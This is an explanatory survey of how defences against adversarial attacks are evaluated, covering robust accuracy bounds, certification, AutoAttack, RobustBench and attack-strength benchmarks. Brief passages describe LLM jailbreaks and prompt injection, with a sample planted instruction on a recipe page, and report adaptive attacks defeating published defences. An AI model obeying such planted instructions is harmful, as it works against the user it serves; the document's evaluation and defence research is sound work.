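# Comparing defences against adversarial attacks when the attacks tried are not exhaustive

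## What a finite set of attacks can show about a defence

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a machine-learning system fail. Researchers have studied such inputs for more than a decade, at first mostly on image classifiers and more recently on large language models. A defence is any change to a model or system meant to make attacks fail, such as retraining the model, rewording its standing instructions or filtering its inputs. The undefended model is the baseline. Anyone choosing between two defences has to attack both and compare the results, but nobody can try every attack.

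An adversarial example, in the narrow sense, is an altered input that a classifier gets wrong. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a cat as a toaster after each pixel is shifted by an amount too small to see. A jailbreak turns a language model against its developer's intentions. If a publisher's chatbot must not reveal how a novel ends, a reader might get the ending by asking for a bedtime story with the same plot. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in material that the model will read on a user's behalf. For example, a recipe page might tell AI assistants to finish with a joke about pirates, so that a user who wanted only a summary gets the joke as well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes jailbreaks, which work against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections,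 which work against the intent of its user.

### What a test of a defence measures

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker may change. A common threat model for image classifiers lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount, called the radius. Some such limit is necessary, since an attacker with no limits could replace the image with one of a different object. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without a threat model a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. They add that an attack that exceeds the stated radius may teach people something useful about the system, but does not break the defence. They also recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers have long done.

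For classifiers, the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. For language models, it is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that an attack achieves under a stated procedure. If the attacker can try repeatedly, ASR@N is the share of goals achieved at least once within N attempts. A goal is often a request, meaning a harmful task from a test set before anyone applies an attack to it. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the response counts as a success. A chatbot that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so a comparison also needs to measure the defended system's utility, or how well it still does its legitimate tasks.

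Two test sets come up repeatedly in work on language models. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours that a model ought to refuse, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 prompt-injection cases. The version described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) has grown to over 900 cases.

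These are collections of tasks, and somebody still has to supply the attacks. A static attack is one that its makers fixed before they saw the defence. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or tunes against the defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires that the defence be complete first, so any later repair to the defence calls for a new adaptive attack. An attack suite, such as AutoAttack for image classifiers, is a fixed collection of attacks that a tester runs on every defence in the comparison. Using the same suite is fair in the sense that every defence faces the same attacks, but those attacks may be harder for some defences to withstand than for others.

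### The measured score is an upper bound

Fix a threat model and $n$ test inputs. Write $r(x,a)=1$ if the defended system still behaves correctly on input $x$ under attack $a$, and $r(x,a)=0$ if it does not. Let $T$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits, and $S$ the suite that somebody actually ran. True robustness $R^*$ is the share of inputs on which no permitted attack works. Measured robustness $R_S$ is the share on which no attack in the suite works:

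$$R^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_{a \in T} r(x,a), \qquad R_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_{a \in S} r(x,a).$$

Since $S$ is part of $T$, the minimum over $T$ cannot be higher than the minimum over $S$. Hence $R_S \ge R^*$ for every defence and every suite.

The inequality assumes that every attack in the suite respects the threat model and that every recorded break is real. A judge that counts refusals as successes can push the measured score below the true one. The notation also treats the system's answer to a given input as fixed, but language models normally pick their words partly at random. Mazeika and colleagues remove the randomness by always taking the most likely next word fragment. Without that step, "works" has to mean "works with some probability".

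It also matters that the minimum is inside the sum, so that it is taken separately for each input. If two attacks each break 20 inputs out of 100, with no overlap, either attack alone leaves a score of 80 per cent, but the two together leave 60. An attacker can pick whichever attack works on each input, so 60 is the relevant figure, and Carlini and colleagues ask for this per-input scoring. Debenedetti and colleagues apply the same rule when they run several attacks on one defence, counting a case as broken if any attack succeeds.

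Suppose we test two defences, A and B, on 100 inputs. Attack 1 breaks A on 10 inputs and B on 30, so $R_S(A)$ is 90 per cent and $R_S(B)$ is 70 per cent, and A looks clearly better. Then somebody studies how A works and tunes an attack to it, which breaks A on 60 inputs. If those 60 include the original 10, A's measured robustness falls to 40 per cent; if there is no overlap, it falls to 30 per cent. A did not change between the two tests. Its first score was accurate for attack 1 but was a very loose upper bound on its robustness.

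The three results establish only that $R^*(A)$ is at most 40 per cent and $R^*(B)$ is at most 70 per cent, so $R^*(B)$ could still be lower than $R^*(A)$. B's 70 per cent comes from attack 1 alone, and nobody has yet spent the same effort on an attack tuned to B.

One can see what would have to be true for the ranking to survive. Call the gap between measured and true robustness $g = R_S - R^*$. Then

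$$R_S(A) - R_S(B) = \big[R^*(A) - R^*(B)\big] + \big[g(A) - g(B)\big].$$

The measured difference between two defences is the true one only if the gap between measured and true robustness is the same for both, and there is little reason to expect that. Carlini and colleagues observe that existing attacks, and the settings people run them with, were developed against existing defences and may work badly on a new one for incidental reasons. Their standard example is gradient masking. Many attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the model's error fastest, and some defences make that gradient useless without removing the images that fool the model. The gap for such a defence is large, though it may be small for a plainer one. On language models, Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences and found no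 attack that was strong against all of them. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published language-model defences and passed 90 per cent ASR on most, though the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

A finite set of attacks is therefore much better at refuting claims of robustness than at supporting them. If the makers of A had claimed at least 80 per cent robustness on those 100 inputs, the tuned attack would have disproved the claim, and no later result could have changed that. An input that has survived every attack so far might still be broken by a later one. How strongly it supports a claim depends on how hard people tried to break it, which the score does not measure.

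### Certified lower bounds

For some systems, $R^*$ can be bounded from below. A verifier is a program that tries to prove, for one input at a time, that no permitted change can alter the answer. For a classifier, it assesses the largest margin by which each wrong label could outscore the right one within the radius. If that margin is negative for every wrong label, the input is safe from all permitted attacks, including ones nobody has invented. The share of inputs with such a proof is the certified accuracy, $L$, and $L \le R^*$. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in their survey *SoK*, describe attack and verification as approaching the same number from two sides.

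With both bounds in hand there is one case in which the order of two defences is settled. If the certified bound for A exceeds the attacked score of B, on the same inputs and under the same threat model, then

$$R^*(A) \ge L(A) > R_S(B) \ge R^*(B).$$

In the example with 100 inputs, the tuned attack has already shown that A is robust on at most 40. If a proof showed that B is robust on at least 45, B would rank ahead of A, and no later attack could reverse that order.

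Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, publish numbers that show the case occurring and also failing to occur. They took small networks that read handwritten digits, each trained by a different defensive method, and tested them on the same 300 images. Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient in many small steps. With pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the results for three of the methods were these:

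| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Certified (lower bound) | Under PGD (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 99.00% | 71.67% | 78.33% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.67% | 83.33% | 85.67% |
| DeepPoly | 98.00% | 82.33% | 85.67% |

CROWN-IBP beats IBP, and no future attack within that radius can reverse the order on those images, since 83.33 exceeds 78.33. The ranges for CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly overlap, so these results don't settle which of the two is better. In a harder test of the same two methods, on networks trained for a radius of 0.1 and attacked at 0.15, CROWN-IBP has the higher certified score (8.00 against 7.33 per cent) but DeepPoly has the higher score under attack (34.33 against 32.00), so which method appears better depends on which score is used.

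Ranges that wide are common because finding the exact worst case is NP-complete, so the known methods can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most verifiers therefore solve an easier problem. They let the network's internal values range over a larger, simpler set than the values it can really take, and compute the worst case over that set. If even this exaggerated worst case is harmless, the proof is sound. If it isn't, the input gets no certificate, but as Li and colleagues stress, the input may be vulnerable or the verifier may just be too crude. Maleki and colleagues ran three verifiers on one digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 500 units, at a radius of 0.1. The crudest certified 12 per cent of the images, an intermediate one 52 per cent, and the tightest, which took about five and a half hours per image, 86 per cent. The classifier's accuracy under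 attack was 90 per cent.

Methods that add random noise to many copies of the input and take a vote do scale to large photographs, but their certificates hold only with high probability and apply to the voting system rather than the bare model. Carlini and colleagues judged in 2019 that the best defences without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness than anything that could be certified. Those estimates depend on the attacks tried, however, and a stronger attack could lower them.

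For language models, it is also hard to define the set of permitted attacks. A small pixel change is easy to define, but someone attacking a chatbot can usually type anything. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, claim a certificate for a language model against all variants of a prompt within a stated number of changed positions. It may not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt. An earlier defence, SmoothLLM, scrambles some characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ characters of the text the attacker appended have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that success declined gradually instead of dropping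 to zero. One of their fitted curves still gives an ASR of about 10 per cent with ten characters changed. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that a jailbreak changed this much fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. But they estimate $\varepsilon$ from the attacks they ran, so the new bound is only as general as that finite suite.

### Chance in the sample, and attacks nobody tried

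So far we have treated the 100 inputs as the only ones of interest. Usually they represent a larger population, such as all photographs a classifier might be given or all requests a chatbot ought to refuse. The estimand is the quantity in that population that a measured rate is meant to estimate. A different draw of 100 inputs would have given a somewhat different score, and a 95 per cent confidence interval expresses the size of this variation. The interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure that would capture the true value 95 per cent of the time if the experiment were repeated many times. For A's 90 survivals out of 100, it runs from about 83 to 94 per cent.

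A score of zero breaks still has uncertainty. If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives an upper 95 per cent limit on the failure rate of roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no successful attack in 100 requests, the true ASR could still be about 3 per cent. Drug safety researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it applies to subgroups as well. Subgroups are easy to overlook in safety benchmarks. If only 40 of the requests concern fraud and none of those attacks succeeds, the ASR on fraud could still be as high as about 7.5 per cent.

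Dividing 3 by the number of cases is valid only if the cases are independent. The 629 cases in the first version of AgentDojo combine 97 user tasks with 27 attackers' goals, so many share a task or a goal and tend to succeed or fail together. Dividing 3 by 629 would therefore overstate what a run with no successful attacks had shown.

The interval of 83 to 94 per cent around A's score does not contain 40 per cent, A's score under attack 2, the tuned attack. The interval is calculated correctly, but it only estimates how A would do under attack 1 on other inputs of the same sort. Testing A on 10,000 inputs would narrow it to about 89.4 to 90.6 per cent but still wouldn't show how A does under attack 2.

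Random testing does not rule out a successful attack, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If none of them fails, the rule of three correctly puts the failure rate below 3 in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. That would reassure anyone worried about accidents, but an attacker who searches for the one bad input may find it and then use it every time.

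Any comparison of defences has two separate sources of uncertainty, sampling error and the attacks nobody tried. Sampling error shrinks as the number of inputs grows, but only more or better attacks, or a proof, can reduce the uncertainty about untried attacks. Medical researchers have long made a similar distinction. When a trial found no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how many patients the trial followed and how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the corresponding distinction for ASRs between reliability (sampling variation) and validity (systematic mismeasurement), and focus mainly on validity.

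A proof removes uncertainty about untried attacks, but not about the choice of test images. CROWN-IBP's certified lead over IBP holds against every permitted attack, but it amounts to 15 images out of 300. Taken separately, the 95 per cent intervals are about 79 to 88 per cent for CROWN-IBP's certified score and 74 to 83 per cent for IBP's score under attack. These intervals overlap, so the lead could be due to chance and might not hold for digits in general.

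## AutoAttack and RobustBench, a fixed attack suite for image classifiers

Many defences proposed for image classifiers between 2017 and 2020 stopped only the attacks they had been tested against. A common reason was gradient masking. Some defences, for example, rounded every pixel to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide an attack. Other defences added randomness, which makes the gradient differ from run to run, or solved an optimisation problem for every image, which makes the gradient very slow to compute.

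*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* described two ways to attack defences that mask gradients. If a defence contains a step with no useful gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient, a method called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). If a defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. The guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 added a check for masking. If attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it, the measured robustness is probably too high. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues observed in 2020 that the developers of several new defences had tested them with adaptive attacks, and that better adaptive attacks still broke many of these defences.

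Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute much of the overestimation of robustness to poorly tuned attacks. PGD, the most popular attack, requires the tester to choose a step size and a loss function, and a poor choice makes the defence look better than it is. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings against every defence. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

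### The four attacks

PGD starts from an image and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the loss $f$, a measure of the model's error:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f(x^{(k)})\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ moves any image outside the permitted region to the nearest permitted image. Standard PGD keeps $\eta$ constant. Croce and Hein found that the loss then levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are very small, and that very small steps gave no better final results. PGD can therefore be a weak attack even with a thousand iterations.

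Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with a step of twice the radius, long enough to cross the permitted region, and shortens it depending on progress, so that it explores widely before refining. With a budget of 100 iterations, it has checkpoints after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, it halves the step size if fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the highest loss found so far has changed since then. After halving, it restarts from the best image found.

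Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers, giving each attack the same budget. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers, but the average difference was small. Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00 per cent, compared with 54.84 per cent for the best PGD version. Switching Auto-PGD to their new loss made a larger difference, reducing the average to 48.53 per cent.

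The usual loss is cross-entropy. A classifier gives each label $j$ a raw score $z_j$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$. For an image with correct label $y$, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

If the classifier is almost certain of the correct label, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can produce this certainty. The label with the highest logit stays the same, so the classifier makes the same decisions and is just as easy to fool.

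Suppose the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct label first. If there are no other labels, $p_y$ is about 0.87 and the gradient is usable. Multiply the logits by 100 and $p_y$ differs from 1 by about $e^{-200}$, which the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds to zero. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

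where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example it equals $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$ before the multiplication and $-(500-300)/(500-100) = -0.5$ after it, because the constant cancels. The loss becomes positive only when some wrong label has overtaken the correct one.

The problem also occurs in published models. One example is a classifier by Atzmon and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories with 10,000 test images. Its cross-entropy gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 81.30 to 79.67 per cent, while Auto-PGD with DLR reduced it to 41.16 per cent. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, plain PGD with cross-entropy also gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

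AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy, then with a version of DLR that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn. This version needs a slightly different denominator because, with the one above, the loss for an attack aimed at the third-placed label would have the same quantity in its numerator and denominator, and would stay at $-1$.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a wrong label, and succeeds if that change is within the radius. Again for nine target labels, it uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between the correct label and the target label as a flat surface. FAB doesn't maximize a loss, so some forms of gradient masking that stop PGD don't affect it.

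Square Attack makes random changes to an image, using only the scores that the classifier returns and no gradients. It is allowed 5,000 queries per image. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks on colour photographs, but the suite includes it in case a defence disrupts the other three.

### Scoring each image by its worst attack

AutoAttack follows the per-input scoring that Carlini and colleagues ask for, and counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose each attack breaks exactly two images out of five:

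| Image | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | broken | robust | broken | broken |
| 2 | broken | robust | broken | robust | broken |
| 3 | robust | broken | broken | robust | broken |
| 4 | robust | robust | robust | broken | broken |
| 5 | robust | robust | robust | robust | robust |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

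The average and the lowest of the four scores are both 60 per cent, but the per-input score is 20 per cent. Carlini criticised DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for averaging over attacks. The per-input rule is stricter and also saves computing time, since each attack needs to run only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed.

Croce and Hein's measurements show the same effect on a smaller scale. The figures below are robust accuracies, in per cent, for five defences on CIFAR-10, each named after the researchers who proposed it. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or slightly less for the last row.

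| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
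| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

DLR and FAB are about equally strong against Wang and Zhang's defence, but the full suite is stronger than either. Of the 10,000 images, FAB failed to break 217 that some other attack broke. Attacks can also differ widely in strength. A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would measure 89 per cent robust accuracy for Pang and colleagues' model, when the true figure is zero. FAB achieves nothing against Xiao and colleagues' defence, while Square is the strongest single attack on it, despite being weak against Carmon's and Madry's.

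### Rankings after the new tests

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, mostly from papers at leading conferences. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The fall exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. In the worst case, a classifier of handwritten digits fell from 64.25 per cent to zero. In the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from 180 restarts of a PGD variant. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models, averaging the gradient over 20 runs. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, but that can hardly explain gaps this large.

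AutoAttack lowered some defences' scores much more than others, which changed their ranking. In the published results, Wang and Zhang's defence scored 66.9 per cent, Carmon's 62.5 and Madry's 47.04. Under AutoAttack, Carmon's scored 59.53 per cent, Madry's 44.04 and Wang and Zhang's 26.93. The original papers had therefore overstated Carmon's robustness by at least 2.97 percentage points and Wang and Zhang's by at least 39.97. Carmon's and Madry's models both use adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. The most robust models that Croce and Hein found on CIFAR-10 all used variations of that method.

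### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on the suite. To enter a defence, researchers must have a public paper and share the trained model with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack on it. Defences are ineligible if their gradients are generally zero, if their answers involve any randomness, or if they run an optimisation for each image. The maintainers argue that such defences mostly make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust, and that no standard test for them is known to be reliable.

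These restrictions make the ranking more trustworthy because they exclude the defences whose robustness is most likely to be greatly overestimated. However, the leaderboard provides no information about the excluded defences, some of which may be good. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and say they chose reliability over openness.

Each RobustBench entry lists two robust accuracies. One is measured with AutoAttack, and the other, the "best known" figure, is the lowest that AutoAttack or any other attack has achieved. The leaderboard ranks models by the best-known figure. Both figures are upper bounds on the model's true robust accuracy. The maintainers do not report certified lower bounds because they consider them too loose for most of these models. A higher rank therefore means that a model has so far withstood the attacks tried on it better than the models below it, for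 one dataset and one limit on the size of the perturbation. The model may rank quite differently under other kinds of perturbation, which other benchmarks cover.

RobustBench ranks whole models, so a model's score depends on more than its defence. On its list from late 2020, two entries used the same network architecture, but the one trained on extra data scored 65.87 per cent and the other 57.14. Someone choosing a training method should compare entries that match in architecture and data. *VanillaBench* (2026) also objects that the leaderboard has no undefended baselines, so a reader can't tell how much each defence reduces ordinary accuracy. The 2020 list did include one network with standard training, which scored 94.78 per cent without attack and zero under attack.

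In 2020, the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list had an accuracy of 65.87 per cent under attack. The current leader, a model from the 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, has 73.71 per cent under attack and 93.68 per cent without. Its training data included 300 million additional synthetic images. Under attack, it still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images, although the changes to each image are small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

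### Defences that AutoAttack overrated

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of Xiao and colleagues' defence, even though it cut the robust accuracy from 52.4 to 18.50 per cent. Square had lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points beyond the three gradient-based attacks, which is the warning sign that Carlini and colleagues had described. Croce and colleagues therefore ran Square from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40 per cent. They then added an automatic warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. The correction would not have changed the order on the 2020 leaderboard, since the neighbouring entries had 29.35 and 1.35 per cent.

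The order did change for MeanSparse, a 2024 defence that adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small deviations of its internal values from their mean. RobustBench's second-placed entry applies MeanSparse to the first-placed network. The combination's accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28 per cent, which would put it 1.57 points ahead of the network alone. Auto-PGD with BPDA, an attack adapted to the added operation, lowers that accuracy to 73.10 per cent, 0.61 points behind the network alone.

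A correction of 2.18 points is small compared with the 40 points that Wang and Zhang's defence lost. But the leading entries are so close together that small errors matter, and a fixed suite is least reliable on defences with new mechanisms, which are often the defences people most want to evaluate. So the maintainers invite adaptive attacks on any entry, but they cannot require them, because such attacks take a lot of expert time and there is no standard way to design them.

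### Ensembles built by an algorithm

If the choice of four attacks is partly arbitrary, a different suite might give different rankings. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, had an algorithm called AutoAE choose the attacks. It starts with an empty ensemble $E$. Let $Q(E)$ be the share of training images that at least one attack in $E$ breaks. At every round AutoAE considers each candidate attack $a$ with each possible number of iterations $t$, and adds the pair with the largest value of

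$$\frac{Q(E + (a,t)) - Q(E)}{t},$$

which is the number of newly broken images per iteration spent. An attack that breaks many images gets no credit for those the ensemble already breaks, so the procedure favours attacks that complement each other. Adding an attack to a larger ensemble never helps more than adding it to a smaller one. From this property Liu and colleagues prove that the result achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best success rate possible with the same candidates and the same total number of iterations. The guarantee covers only the model and images used to build the ensemble.

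Liu and colleagues built two attack ensembles, one for each of two ways of limiting the perturbation, using older adversarially trained models that ranked 49th and 14th on their respective lists. They then ran the ensembles unchanged on 45 of the top defences on RobustBench. The ensembles lowered robust accuracy below the lowest previously known figure for 29 of these defences. The reduction was under 0.1 percentage points for 22 of the 29, and the largest was 3.28 points (from 67.68 to 64.40).

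This suggests that AutoAttack is fairly reliable, at least on defences that satisfy the entry rules. An independent check would be stronger evidence, because AutoAE's candidates were all gradient-based and included Auto-PGD and FAB. A very different kind of attack might have found more. Even AutoAE's small improvements changed some rankings. The models in fourth and fifth place on the list for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, had accuracies of 26.24 and 25.32 per cent under AutoAttack but 24.80 and 25.00 per cent under AutoAE, so they changed places.

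### Measuring the strength of the attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared the attacks themselves, testing 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. It limited each implementation to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. Without such a limit, an attack can look stronger only because it used more computing time.

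For every image they recorded the smallest perturbation with which an attack fooled the model. These values give a curve of robust accuracy against radius, and a stronger attack has less area under its curve. They also constructed an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any of the implementations had found. If $\rho$ is the accuracy without attack, $\varepsilon_0$ the radius at which the ideal attack has broken every image, $A$ the area under an attack's curve up to $\varepsilon_0$ and $A^\ast$ the area for the ideal attack, then

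$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^\ast}.$$

An attack scores 0 if it never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ and 1 if it always matches the ideal attack. For example, if $\rho\,\varepsilon_0 = 9$, $A = 4.5$ and $A^\ast = 3$, the optimality is $4.5/6$, or 75 per cent. The ideal attack is only the best of those tested, so a smaller perturbation may exist even when an attack scores 1.

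Auto-PGD aimed at several wrong labels in turn scored an average of 97.6 per cent over five CIFAR-10 models when the limit applied to each pixel separately. No attack reached 100 per cent under any limit, which supports the use of a suite. The differences between versions of the same attack are more troubling. When the limit applied to the sum of all pixel changes, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, but the version in the ART software library scored about 26 per cent. ART restarted the attack five times by default instead of once, so it used up its budget early. On ImageNet, with a limit on each pixel, the original code scored 39.1 per cent and another library's version scored 97 per cent. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used the cross-entropy loss by default, while the library used the DLR loss. Two laboratories could therefore both report robust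 accuracy "under Auto-PGD" after running attacks of very different strength.

### Signs that an attack has failed

When an attack fails to find an adversarial image, the model may be robust or the attack's search may have gone wrong. A faulty search is suggested by a gradient that is exactly zero in most coordinates, as with Atzmon and colleagues' classifier, or by a gradient-free attack that outperforms the gradient-based ones. Croce and Hein noticed a third sign. On most of the models where ordinary PGD beat Auto-PGD, PGD's best step size was the most extreme one they tried, twice the radius, which they attribute to gradient masking.

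Cinà and colleagues also ran each attack with no limit on how much it could change the image. An attacker who may replace the image completely should always be able to fool the classifier, so a success rate below 100 per cent indicates a faulty attack. In one library, an attack called BB reached only 42.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 in this test. They also found that many implementations return the last image they tried, which is not always the best one, so a tester can miss a successful attack.

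Running an attack for longer is a poor check by itself. Accuracy under attack may stop falling because the model is robust, but it can also level off because PGD's step size is badly chosen. If changing the loss or shortening the step then makes the model misclassify more images, the attack caused the earlier plateau.

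## ImageNet-UA and MultiRobustBench, scores over many kinds of attack

Each RobustBench list ranks classifiers under a single limit on how far an attacker may change the pixels. The most common limit, $L_\infty$, caps the change to each colour value separately. An $L_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot if the rest hardly change. An $L_1$ limit caps the sum of the absolute changes. An attacker could also shift an object sideways by one pixel. Most people wouldn't notice, but the colour values along the object's edges can change by far more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A model trained only on small pixel changes may therefore fail against a slight warp, and an $L_\infty$ test would not reveal this.

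A score for one norm can also rank defences in the wrong order. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained against $L_\infty$ attacks and the other against $L_2$ attacks. Under $L_\infty$ attack, the first kept 38.9 per cent accuracy and the second 34.1 per cent. Over eight attacks of other kinds, the first averaged 10.0 per cent and the second 13.9 per cent. There is little theory to predict which further attacks a defence will withstand (*Position*, 2024), so testers have to run them.

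### The attacks in ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann and colleagues built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, for attacks that the makers of a defence did not foresee. The paper changed a good deal between versions, including its main score. The October 2023 version has 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and uses eight for the score. JPEG changes the image in the compressed form that JPEG files use. Elastic warps the image, Pixel makes it blocky, and Glitch shifts the colours within horizontal bars. Wood overlays rings, Snow overlays snowflakes, Gabor overlays a noise pattern, and Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons. The other eleven attacks are for tuning defences and fuller tests.

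In every attack, a function $A$ turns the original image $x$ and a list of adjustable numbers $\delta$ into the attacked image, $x' = A(x,\delta)$. For Snow, $\delta$ sets the brightness of each flake. The attacker uses PGD to find the $\delta$ that does the most damage, subject to a limit $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the attack. Optimising $\delta$ instead of choosing it at random lowers an ordinary ResNet-50's average accuracy over the attacks from 55.2 to 1.6 per cent. The benchmark's rules require a defence to let the attacker compute gradients, and forbid training on the test attacks.

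The strengths of different attacks, such as 0.05 for Wood and 15 for Snow, have no common unit. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers calibrated strengths by how well a defence could do against them. For CIFAR-10, they started with a small $\varepsilon$ and doubled it until the accuracy of an adversarially trained model fell below 40 per cent. They used a similar procedure for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, and chose six strengths for each attack.

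The 2023 version has low, medium and high attack strengths, and mainly reports results for medium. Kaufmann and colleagues asked people to label the attacked images to check that the subject was still recognisable. A majority vote of four people was correct on 95.4 per cent of the unattacked images and 91.2 per cent of the attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2 per cent. People marked 16 per cent of its images as corrupted or ambiguous, so a model that fails on one of those has not clearly made a mistake.

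### From a ratio to a plain mean

The earlier version of the paper scored a model $f$ against an attack $A$ by dividing its accuracy by the accuracy that training against $A$ itself can achieve:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,f) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,f)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

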